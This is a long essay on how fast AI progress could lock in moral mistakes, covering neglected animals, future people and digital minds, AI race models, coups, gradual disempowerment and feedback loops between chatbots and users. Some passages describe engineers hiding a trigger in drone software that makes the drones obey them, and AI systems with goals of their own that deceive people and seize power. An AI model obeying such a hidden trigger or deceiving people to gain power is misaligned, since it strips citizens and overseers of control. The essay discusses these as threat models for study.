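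There may be mistakes that nobody has thought of. Williams gives the example of the two halves of the human brain. Perhaps each half has its own mind, and the bundle of nerves between them lets the dominant mind give orders to the subordinate one. In that case America would have some 300 million slaves whose boredom and frustration nobody has tried to relieve. This is very unlikely, but it shows how a whole population could escape notice.

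Playing safe on each question separately will not work, because there is often danger on both sides. A country that fights fewer wars may spare innocent people or abandon them to a tyrant. Williams therefore recommends that societies make intellectual progress quickly and stay flexible, with laws that are easy to change and savings to pay for reforms. He thinks this deserves sacrifices on the scale of a war. But he wants moral understanding to grow along with technical knowledge, and he asks what would have happened if Genghis Khan had known how to build nuclear missiles.

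### Whose goals could be ignored

Almost everyone alive today would be outside the deciding group. If it had 300 members, it would include about one person in 27 million. A company answers mainly to its owners, its customers and its own government, and a government answers mainly to its voters. A farmer in Malawi who isn't an owner, a customer or an American voter has little chance to tell an American AI company what he wants.

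Outsiders today are protected partly by their ability to refuse to cooperate, or to fight. *Meet the Players* explains this with Alice and Bob. If Alice has a plan that would gain her more than Bob would lose, he will still resist it, and he may even attack first if he sees it coming. This is dangerous, but it gives Alice a reason to look for a plan that Bob can accept. If her technology made resistance hopeless, she would no longer have that reason.

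Future people may be by far the largest group. Williams considers the possibility that humanity will spread to billions of colonies, each with billions of people, and last for millions of years. These people can't vote, and a politician who spends money on them has to justify it to voters who won't live to see the benefits.

It is also hard to speak for future generations. Danaher notes that writers on the future often expect enormous changes in technology but little change in values. If values do change, someone who builds the world she would have wanted for her great-grandchildren may leave them with one they hate. Prohibition was a milder case of this. The United States wrote the ban on alcohol into its constitution instead of just giving Congress the power to restrict it, so later legislators, who had seen the effects, needed a supermajority to repeal it. Williams recommends instead that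 laws lapse unless people who have lived under them choose to keep them.

We have fairly good numbers for farmed land animals. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, counts 87.9 billion land animals slaughtered in 2024, or about 2,800 every second. That number rose 1.85 per cent from 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87 per cent. The number of fish is unknown because the UN data record fish by weight. Since 2013, farms have produced more fish by volume than fishing boats have caught.

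Even people who want to help animals can overlook billions of them. Until 2024, Faunalytics counted only cows, chickens, pigs and sheep. When its researchers added the other species, they found that people killed about 4.2 billion ducks in 2024, more than cows, pigs and sheep combined.

Animals can't vote or bring a complaint, and the law in most countries treats farm animals as property. Official statistics are also collected for purposes other than tracking how animals live. The highlights in FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) give meat production as 374 million tonnes, a figure that a ministry needs for understanding its food supply but that doesn't measure the animals' welfare. Change would also disrupt employment. Williams estimates that half a million people in meat processing would need other work if America went vegan.

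Wild animals have even less representation, since nobody owns most of them and the slaughter figures don't include those that live on land. Someone who cares about individual animals may want to relieve hunger and disease in a forest, while a conservationist may want everyone to leave the forest alone. A group powerful enough to do either would have to choose between them.

### Possible digital minds

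Only forecasts are available for digital minds. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about computer systems with subjective experience and a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a human's. The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that such minds are possible, a 20 per cent chance that they will exist by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance that they will exist by 2050. Assuming that the first arrives by 2040 and is based on machine learning, the median respondent expected that digital minds could together match the capacity for welfare of a billion humans within five years. Caviola and Saad warn that people who take digital minds seriously were probably over-represented in their sample, so the figures may well be too high.

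The public is more doubtful. Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide* reports a survey that asked 1,202 people in the United States whether future AI could ever be conscious. Forty-five per cent thought it impossible, 23 per cent thought it possible, and the rest were unsure. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares the public with people who work on AI. About half of each group strongly rejected the idea that AI models are or will become conscious. But only 42 per cent of those who work on AI strongly rejected the idea that AI would ever need protections like human rights, and 21 per cent were neutral.

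An AI system might deserve moral consideration even if it isn't conscious. Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously* describes a report by philosophers and AI researchers, including Chalmers, who suggest that a system might qualify by having experiences or by pursuing goals through something like beliefs and desires. Most of the experts Caviola and Saad asked doubted that a system without experiences could have any welfare. If they are right, a system could have goals and still have no interests that anyone should respect.

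A few companies have begun to take precautions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the AI company Anthropic included a welfare assessment in the documentation of its Claude Opus 4 model and allowed some models to end conversations with persistently abusive users. The blogger thezvi reports in *Arguments About AI Consciousness Remain Highly Motivated and At Best Overconfident* that Anthropic's terms of service now also forbid sustained and needless cruelty to its models. These measures require little of the company and make sense even if the models are unlikely to have experiences.

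Research on AI consciousness has not settled much. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Does Treating AI as a Conscious Entity Make It More Dangerous?* describes an experiment by Cameron Berg, who runs a non-profit that studies AI consciousness, and a colleague. They used sentences about contentment or fear to find the matching patterns of activity inside language models, then triggered these patterns while the models read descriptions of two arbitrary environments. When asked, the models tended to prefer the environment paired with the positive pattern, even if the text was identical. Berg concludes that internal states influence what the models do, but not that the models feel anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth finds the result unsurprising, because the models learned from human writing both what emotions look like and how people respond to them.

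Digital minds would have little voice for a reason that doesn't apply to animals such as hens. A company can train a language model to claim feelings or to deny them, so its testimony is poor evidence either way. In *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, objects that Anthropic trains Claude on a document that treats its consciousness as an open question, and that Claude then writes about its "inner life" to millions of users. A model's testimony would be just as unreliable if a company trained it to say it has no inner life.

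Suleyman believes that current systems can't suffer, and that concern for welfare should go to people, animals and the natural environment. He also says that developers have no right to create conscious beings, and that he would call for everyone to stop if consciousness began to emerge. His position therefore depends on somebody being able to recognize when that happens. Companies would have a financial reason to overlook the signs, since protecting AI systems could limit how companies train and use them. In 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for the possible arrival of digital minds.

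### What if the questions have no answers?

Some people think value questions have no right answers. A reader of *the possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, a blog post about Williams's argument, accepts that people in a hundred years may see moral catastrophes in 2025, but says there is "no one true reference frame" from which to judge. If so, it might seem pointless to wait for answers before building the technology.

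Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so a whole society can be wrong about morality, as it can be about the age of the Earth. Williams assumes realism and says his paper is mainly for other realists. He thinks that even a Nazi who sincerely believed he was improving the world led a spectacularly unsuccessful life morally. Some philosophers would excuse a person who couldn't have known better, but that wouldn't undo the harm to the victims. Realism also makes lock-in more worrying in one respect, because a mistaken society might be content forever and never discover its mistake.

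Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths, but they can still make sense of getting a value question wrong. *Meet the Players* describes ethics as a negotiation within each person about which intuitions to keep as values and which to dismiss as biases. On this account, someone gets a value question wrong by acting on an intuition he would give up if he knew more and thought longer. Suppose a ruler has his AI system bar women from public office forever. Ten years later, after watching his daughter grow up, he is ashamed of the rule. He can regret it without believing that it violated a moral truth, because he now wants women to be able to hold office and can't undo the rule.

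An anti-realist also has reason to distrust whatever he happens to think on the day he decides. If the order of two questions can change what professional philosophers would do about a trolley, a ruler's instructions to an AI system might depend on what he discussed earlier that day, and if he can't revise them, the effect of that timing becomes permanent. Some of the questions are also partly factual. An anti-realist who cares about suffering can be wrong about whether fish feel pain, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

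The objection still matters, because *Meet the Players* allows that reflection may settle a person's values into any of several consistent sets. In that case an anti-realist has no single answer to wait for. He must also decide which kinds of reflection to trust, since a ruler who has been flattered for ten years may come to regret his best decisions. Reflection may also leave a cruel ruler cruel. A realist can call him mistaken, but the ruler might agree and still not change, since philosophers are split 41 to 39 per cent on whether moral judgements motivate people by their very nature. An anti-realist who cares about the ruler's victims has as much reason as a realist to stop him while that is still possible.

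## In which scenarios does the technology arrive first?

Whether anyone could still stop such a ruler depends on how the technology arrives. It could arrive in several ways, all of which could happen within a single decade. It might come in a general rush of inventions, at the end of a race, or in the hands of people planning a coup. It might also come without any dramatic event, as people hand one job after another to machines or adopt the opinions that machines repeat to them.

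### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that all the discoveries and inventions made between 1925 and 2025 had come within ten years of 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic test follows about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed they would have chosen a quite different and far riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

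If technology advanced ten times faster, people still couldn't think ten times faster, and many institutions would keep to fixed timetables. If human thought and institutions sped up equally, the same history would happen sooner. During the Covid pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings 15 days ahead. At ten times the pace, a month's delay would matter as much as ten months do now. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to a century in which technology advances as usual but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

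AI would speed up research most in fields where people can make progress by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and least where they have to wait for slow or expensive experiments, as in drug development. Moral philosophy needs no laboratory, but it may gain less than mathematics because philosophers cannot check an argument about whether a digital mind matters the way mathematicians can check a proof. Even if an AI system found the right answer quickly, voters and judges would need time to understand it and decide whether to believe it.

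Suppose companies build AI workers that plausibly have interests of their own, and a parliament has a year to decide whether these workers should vote. If it refuses, nobody represents them. But as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, giving each copy a vote would hand most political power to whichever digital minds copy themselves fastest. The parliament would probably put off the decision. Meanwhile, the companies would make billions of copies and treat them as property, and whole industries would come to depend on them. A later parliament could still free the digital minds, as earlier ones freed slaves, but it would face owners with a great deal of money at stake.

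Claims in space may be much harder to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that less than a minute of the Sun's output would be enough to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes, one for each galaxy we could reach, to 99 per cent of the speed of light. They also think a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack, partly because the defenders could surround it with dust that would destroy anything arriving that fast. If so, the first to settle a star system would keep it. Their claim about defence is tentative, because they know of no standard treatment of this military question.

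### How fast AI is moving

The case for a century of technological progress in a decade rests on how fast research effort could grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the research effort that AI systems could supply grows at least 25-fold. Each year, the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold, which multiplied together give the 25-fold figure. Human researchers do most of the work today, so total research effort grows slowly. Once AI systems contribute as much as humans, the total would grow almost as fast as AI research effort.

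More research effort doesn't produce proportionally more discoveries, because the easy ones are made first and researchers duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total effort would have to double roughly every year to fit a century of progress into a decade. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer make training runs bigger and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years, which in their model produces more than 300 years of progress.

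This model assumes that thinking can substitute for the other things research needs. But more researchers can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fast fields could make up for slow ones, and that millions of AI researchers could design far better experiments. They also report a less favourable model, which they credit to Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel. In that model, the same ten-million-fold increase speeds up progress only slightly more than tenfold, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. They concede that on these assumptions the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

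Technology could arrive before value questions are answered even if a decade brought less than a century's worth of progress. Legislatures already struggle to keep up with digital technology, and they would struggle much more if thirty years of technology arrived in ten.

How fast AI progresses also depends on whether it can improve itself. AI systems that do research could find better methods for building AI, which would yield better AI researchers, and so on. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with the first successful office photocopier, the Xerox 914 of 1959. It presumably helped Xerox's engineers design the next photocopier, but the effect was so small that it died out almost at once. For AI's self-improvement to continue, each doubling of research effort has to at least double performance, many times in a row. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the chance of this is roughly even.

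The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, with length counted as the time a skilled human would need. Early in 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse cited a doubling of this length every seven months, or about a threefold increase a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about a seventeenfold increase a year. By May 2026, the best systems had reached about 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

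Tillman (2026) thinks a recent speed-up in general AI capabilities is likely due to test-time scaling, which means giving a system more computing power while it works on an answer, mostly so that it can reason at length first. If he is right, part of the speed-up may come from developers exploiting a new method, and progress may not continue at the same rate once they have used most of what the method offers.

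Test scores are also weaker evidence of research ability than they appear, because an AI system that can write a program in an hour may still be poor at judging which programs are worth writing. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even hard tests consist of well-defined tasks with quick feedback, whereas researchers have to choose a direction, coordinate with other teams and sometimes wait days for a result.

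### A race in which builders skimp

Anyone who expects powerful AI to bring a century of progress in ten years has a reason to want it first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the race to be first affects caution. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

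A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and a win is worth 0.5 to it, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, so it also loses 0.005. The two effects cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its choice.

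For n teams without information, the safety level at which nobody wants to change is

safety = μ / (e × n),

or full safety if this comes to 1 or more. With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If there are two teams but they are only half as hostile, both choose full safety. A high μ also helps, because a team then gains little by cutting corners.

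Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger. If the two hostile teams each learn their own capability, or both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has less room for caution. They also found that extra teams usually add danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

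The model covers precautions against accidents, and the incentives are different for reflection on values. In the model, teams take precautions only because a disaster would hurt the winner too. A team that wins with narrow aims gets what it wanted, and the people and animals it forgot bear the loss. Competition might therefore lead teams to give up reflection sooner than safety. But reflection can also slow a team down much less. A company can pay twenty people to think about animals and foreigners while its engineers carry on at full speed, and it loses time only if the group's conclusions require it to change something.

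Enmity depends partly on values. If each team expected the other to share the benefits with everyone, a rival's victory would be easier to accept and, according to the model, both teams would take fewer risks.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a game, Intelligence Rising, in which players act out such a race as AI companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. The three lead facilitators looked back on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. The companies generally ended up racing each other, and they stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Even when players agreed to slow down, they found it difficult to trust each other, and deception was common.

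The losers of a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. This fits the model's assumption that rivals can accept terrible risks to avoid losing. Teams also often reached transformative AI at the same time, so none could impose its aims on the others. The facilitators came to think that success depends on an agreement that lets democratic and non-democratic governments keep their autonomy. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided such an agreement protected Western states.

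These games are weak evidence about how often real companies would race. The designers built the game around race-like conditions, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and the findings come from three people's memories of games they ran. The gap between what companies in the games told governments and what they did is more informative, because the players chose that behaviour.

During such a race, nobody decides how much the winner owes the losers, or what either side owes beings that neither represents. If one side wins outright, it can leave these questions unanswered permanently, but if several sides finish together, each can still force the others to bargain, at least on behalf of its own people.

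### A small group takes power

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a scenario in which a US government project wins the AI race and tries to establish American control over AI development everywhere. Even if the project avoided war and kept control of its systems, the people running it could seize power for themselves. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a harmful lock-in as high in this scenario and medium in the other three they examine, which include continuing roughly as today and an international halt. These ratings are their own judgements. Their institute favours the halt, but they still rate the risk of lock-in under a halt as medium.

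Until now, no dictator could rule alone. He needed soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse his orders or support somebody else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI could remove this limit. If machines that follow one person's orders can do all these jobs, that person no longer needs anyone else's cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar discuss in a separate paper how a small group might seize power this way.

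Suppose a democracy replaces most of its army with drones from a single manufacturer. The manufacturer's chief executive and three engineers hide an instruction in the software that makes the drones obey them after a certain signal. They wait until the government has retired most of its human soldiers, then send the signal and occupy parliament overnight. The drones would follow an order to fire on the crowd outside, which some officers in an ordinary coup would refuse.

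The plotters would fail if an inspector found the instruction, or if somebody else had kept an army of comparable strength. They would also fail if their drones were less obedient than they thought, so a coup of this kind requires good alignment. A group inside the government could try the same thing openly, by having the software obey the president personally instead of the constitution.

A group could also become dominant without using force. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. But if growth keeps accelerating, the leader's relative advantage keeps increasing. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, two economies follow the same accelerating path, but one starts a step ahead. The leading economy is about 20 times as large as the other after one step and about 150 times as large after two. The others would then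 have to accept whatever terms its owners offered, even if those owners had never harmed anyone.

The plotters assume answers to the questions of who is entitled to rule and how much say everyone else should have. Nearly everyone else loses, probably including many of the plotters' supporters. This may be the hardest of these outcomes to reverse, because nobody is left whose refusal could stop the new rulers.

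### People lose influence step by step

People could also lose their influence without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and others that MacAskill and Moorhouse draw on, is about what happens when governments, economies and cultures no longer need people to take part. Competition has often served people well, because a company that wanted to grow had to please its customers and attract workers. If AI systems can do the work better, competition rewards whoever replaces people with them.

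In one scenario, a bank lets an AI system approve small loans because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff. Customers get better terms, so other banks copy it, and soon the systems handle large loans too. The regulator can't follow millions of automated decisions, so it buys an AI system to check them. Ministers then rely on a third system to assess the regulator's work. Twenty years later, elections still take place, but nobody in the banks or the government could run the financial system without AI or explain why one town gets credit and another doesn't.

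Each step in handing decisions to machines is voluntary, and most steps help somebody. Nobody settles which choices people should keep even if machines would choose better, because no single step seems to require it. Employees lose influence first. Owners may lose it later, since an owner who often overrules the system on principle will do worse than one who leaves it alone. Eventually, the economy may serve goals that succeed in competition but that no person would have chosen.

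A bank could hand its decisions back to people at any time, but it would lose customers to banks that didn't. A country could order all its banks to do so, but it would then fall behind other countries. The whole process is therefore much harder to reverse than any of its parts. Reversing it also gets harder with time, because people forget how to do the work.

People who stop being useful might keep their influence. Pensioners no longer work, but in many countries they are still among the voters politicians fear most. However, pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves. An economy run by machines might have nobody with such reasons to protect people who no longer contribute.

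Uncertainty about digital minds makes this even harder. People may lose influence sooner if governments give AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, but refusing gives any systems with goals of their own more reason to deceive people and seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention both dangers. A government that doesn't know whether the systems have interests also can't tell how much it would sacrifice by refusing.

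### AI systems repeat today's opinions back to us

An AI system learns from what people write and from the answers they prefer. If millions of people then ask it what to think, it may strengthen the opinions it learned, and developers will train the next system on what those people write. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) warns that this could preserve moral mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. A chatbot trained on the respectable opinions of 1700 would have told its users that slavery was normal, and many of them might have stopped questioning it.

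*ProgressGym: Alignment with a Millennium of Moral Progress* uses texts written between 1221 and 2022 to train 18 language models, a small and a large one for each of nine centuries. It then sets three tests for methods of aligning AI. In the first, an AI system has to keep up with human values as they change from century to century. In the second, it has to anticipate later values. In the third, the system and a simulated population influence each other, and the test measures whether the population still moves towards the values of later centuries.

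Like the medieval example, the tests are weak because they treat later values as better ones. An AI system would also score well for anticipating a moral mistake that spread. The project was therefore more useful for studying how AI might slow moral change than for finding out which changes are improvements.

A year later, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out how such a loop could mislead a whole population. Suppose a hundred people are estimating, on a numerical scale, how much pain a fish can feel, and each regularly receives some unreliable evidence. They tell an AI system their current estimates, and it combines them and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimate. They therefore count their own evidence twice, become overconfident, and pass this confidence back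 to the AI system, which spreads it to the others.

Whether the group reaches the truth depends on how much the users and the AI system trust each other. A trust of 1 means taking someone's view as seriously as your own, and 0 means ignoring it. The outcome depends on the number of users multiplied by the trust the system places in each user and by the trust each user places in the system. If this product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually approaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the loop amplifies itself, and the group becomes confident in a wrong answer even though new evidence keeps coming in. With a hundred users, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough to push the product above 1. In numerical tests, the estimates approached the truth when the product was 0.9 and settled on a false value in all 15 runs when it was 1.1.

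Qiu and colleagues call this a weak condition, but how to apply it is less clear with more users. With a million users, tiny amounts of trust would seem to be enough. But they point out that people trust each member of a large group less, and that a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. In the mathematical result, "wrong" also means any value other than the exact truth, so the result alone doesn't show that the errors would be large. And the loop works only if people forget that the AI system learned from them, because someone who knew this could discount its report.

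They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with different opinions. The topics came from an internet forum and included whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority, the same language model with access to everyone's opinions, and then revised their own. On the Ginsburg question, they began in two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly all held almost the same view. This shows that the loop can work with opinions in ordinary language as well as with numbers. But the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and gave them no friends to argue with and no experiences of their own, so some convergence was to be expected.

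Finally, they looked at WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. After new versions were released, the range of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower. They consider this the first evidence from everyday use of a loop that reinforces people's beliefs. In some cases, however, diversity rose over time, perhaps because people discovered more uses for the models. The drops could also reflect a change in who was using the models. A new version that is better at programming, for example, might attract programmers, whose messages would resemble one another even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

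This scenario harms beings that people today already neglect, such as farmed animals, and future people who would have benefited if opinion had changed. The neglected question is whichever one most people now get wrong, so it is hard to name. Undoing the damage would be technically easy, since developers could train a model on other material or have it present unpopular arguments. But they would have to want to do this, and a population that has grown more confident in its mistakes sees less reason for it.

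### What would make lock-in last?

Past regimes fell because supporters changed sides, subjects rebelled, heirs changed course or foreign armies invaded. For lock-in to last, a regime would need protection against all of these. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several technologies that could provide it. They recommend Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) as the best long discussion of lock-in.

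The most important technology may be the ability to copy a loyal AI system exactly. A regime could store a system whose loyalty it had tested and replace its officials with fresh copies every year. Religions and constitutions have lasted for centuries partly because people could copy the texts without changing them. But each generation had to interpret those texts for itself, and judges have found rights in old constitutions that the drafters never imagined. By storing an AI system, a regime would also keep the same interpreter.

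Surveillance and reliable lie detection could expose rebels before they organised. A free society might build the same tools to catch terrorists or coup plotters, and so create much of what a later dictator would need. Advances in neuroscience might let believers make their own faith, and their children's, almost impossible to lose. Two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty forever, even if both came to regret it. A world government would have no foreign rivals, so its constitution could last an extremely long time.

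All this is far from certain to work. A stored official from 2040 knows nothing about what happened after 2040. If the regime lets its officials learn, their loyalty may change along with their knowledge, and if it doesn't, they will deal badly with new problems. There is still no agreed method for making a very capable AI system reliably loyal even once. A regime that freezes its ideas while rivals keep improving theirs may lose to them, so it would probably need to rule the whole world or be very easy to defend.

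A very stable regime is also likely to fall eventually. If it has a 1 per cent chance of falling in each century, it has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand. To last for millions of years, it would have to reduce that risk almost to zero. This is a reason to doubt predictions of eternal rule, but even a regime that lasted only a thousand years would rule over forty generations.

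Much would depend on whose orders the machines follow. The founder's granddaughter can free the prisoners on her first day if the machines obey whoever holds office, but not if they obey the founder's written instructions, even if she controls everything else and no one alive still agrees with him.

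## Can the value questions be left to AI systems?

The founder binds his granddaughter because he programmed his own opinions into the machines. He could have told them to find out what is right and act on that instead. A superintelligence would reason better than any human. If it were also aligned, people could ask it whether fish matter and how to divide the galaxies, so spending decades on these questions first might seem odd.

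In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an objection to their own advice, that alignment is the only problem worth working on now. On this view, if superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over, and no other preparation will matter. If it is aligned, it can deal with the remaining problems.

They accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand today makes a difference only until the AI arrives. Perhaps a philosopher who spends the next five years on the moral status of fish is in the same position.

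### When a question can wait

A question can safely wait if it comes up only after AI systems can help with it, and if people can still act on the answer by then. MacAskill and Moorhouse think many important problems fail one of these tests.

Some problems come too early for AI to help solve them. AI that can mislead a whole electorate may exist before AI that can help govern such systems. People could also use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company. A later, wiser superintelligence might be able to explain why this was wrong, but it would be working for the people who had seized power.

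People settle other problems before they arise. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which may affect how many drones each country builds later. The last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect important new agreements around 2027. A diplomat drafting a clause on property in space that year will probably be thinking about the Moon, not other galaxies. People also need time to learn. A minister who must judge an AI system's advice about digital minds should know something about the subject before the crisis begins, and voters who would prefer a different minister have to wait for an election.

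Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. A guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources is worth more to most governments than a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Two rivals might therefore both promise to share if they win. Once one has won, it no longer has a reason to make that promise.

People can also delay when a question has to be answered. For example, if countries agreed not to send probes beyond the Solar System for now, they could ask a superintelligence how to govern space before anyone started to claim it.

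These tests give a mixed result for the value questions. Nobody needs to know today whether ten billion plain lives are better than one billion wonderful ones, as long as nobody populates a planet before the question is answered. But people can't leave it to a superintelligence to decide who should control it. They also have to decide in advance what it should do when its instructions conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI system that must obey both the US Constitution and the President, who then gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Before they switch the system on, its developers need to decide how confident it must be that an order is unconstitutional to refuse it.

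Developers also decide what kind of adviser people get. They could build one that flatters its users, or one that encourages them to question their views.

### Giving an AI a procedure

Indirect normativity means giving an AI a procedure for finding out what is good instead of a finished answer. The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, from 2004. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It then acts on the wishes they would share.

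Suppose a hundred people live by a bay and boil crabs alive for dinner. Today 80 of them want to continue and 20 want to stop. An AI predicts what each villager would want after learning all the relevant facts and discussing them with the others for years. Suppose crabs feel pain, and 65 of the 80 approve of boiling them only because they think crabs don't. The AI then predicts that 85 villagers would oppose boiling and 15 would support it. It protects the crabs because most villagers would want that, although they don't know it yet.

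The villagers also disagree about building a casino. After the same process, 55 want it and 45 don't. The AI leaves the decision to them because the split is too even for it to act on. When they wonder whether doctors should redesign their children's personalities, the AI finds that the villagers' eventual view depends on who happens to speak first. Yudkowsky called this kind of unpredictability "spread", and he wanted the AI to hold back where there was a lot of it. He also wanted the AI to need less certainty before stopping people from doing something they would regret than before doing something for them that they can't yet understand.

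The procedure has advantages over programming in a list of values. It doesn't preserve today's opinions, and it gives the programmers' wishes no more weight than anyone else's. Yudkowsky meant it only as a starting point, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better.

But the AI must know what the villagers want now before it can work out what they would want later, and their behaviour is ambiguous evidence of what they want. In a comment on *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong 2016), a post about AI systems that learn people's goals by observing them, jessicata gave the example of someone who eats apples. He may like them, or he may dislike them and eat them irrationally. If he behaves the same way in both cases, the AI can't tell which is true however long it watches.

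Armstrong worried that such a system might also create the wishes it is supposed to discover. If it assumes that people always act rationally, it could force heroin on a man, hear him ask for more, and conclude that he wanted to be drugged. In reply, jessicata described a system that treats the man's tastes as a fact its own actions can't change. It assigns a 40 per cent chance that he likes heroin, which would make a dose worth 5 to him, and a 60 per cent chance that he dislikes it, which would make a dose worth −5. The expected value of a dose is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so the system doesn't give him any. The two systems treat the man very differently only because of an assumption about people that a programmer made at the start.

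### Whose wishes go in?

The AI consulted only the hundred villagers, not the tourists who come every summer, the villagers' great-grandchildren, or the 50,000 crabs in the bay.

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued that designers who want an AI to follow society's views must decide whose views count, how to identify them, and how to combine them. Each decision can change the result. If the AI counts everyone equally, the casino's supporters win by 55 to 45. If it weighs wishes by their strength and the opponents care three times as much, the opponents win by 135 to 55, and the AI might forbid the casino.

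According to Baum, designers have to make these decisions at the beginning and can't leave them to the AI. An AI that asked people who should be included would first need to know which people to ask. The procedure can therefore settle many value questions, but somebody has to decide who is included before it starts.

Including all humans is the obvious choice, since anyone who chose a narrower group would have to justify leaving the others out. But Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are what AI should be aligned with, and point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Yudkowsky's procedure offers some protection, because a sadist might stop enjoying cruelty if he knew more, and if he still enjoyed it, the others would outvote him. It offers much less protection if most people are cruel or indifferent to the same victims.

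The crabs survived only because 65 villagers cared about pain and were merely wrong about the facts. If those villagers had known about the pain and not minded, the AI would have had no reason to interfere. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), Adrià Moret proposes that an AI should directly take into account the interests of all sentient beings, including animals and possible digital minds. He thinks this would make astronomical amounts of suffering much less likely.

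A defender of the original version could answer that if animals ought to have a say, wiser humans will presumably see this, and the procedure can then add them. The defender could also say that if the designers include the wrong beings at the start, it may be impossible to remove them. This is a reasonable argument for caution about membership, but starting with only humans exposes animals to a risk of exclusion that no human faces. Few people outside Norway would accept a similar proposal to consult only Norwegians because wise Norwegians would include everyone else.

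Including animals is difficult too. A crab that knew enough to have an opinion about the casino would hardly be a crab any more, so it makes more sense to ask what is good for crabs than what they would want on reflection. But then somebody has to supply a theory of what is good for them. And if every being counts equally, the crabs together count for 500 times as much as the villagers. Digital minds could quickly gain the same advantage by copying themselves.

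### Does the philosophy have to come first?

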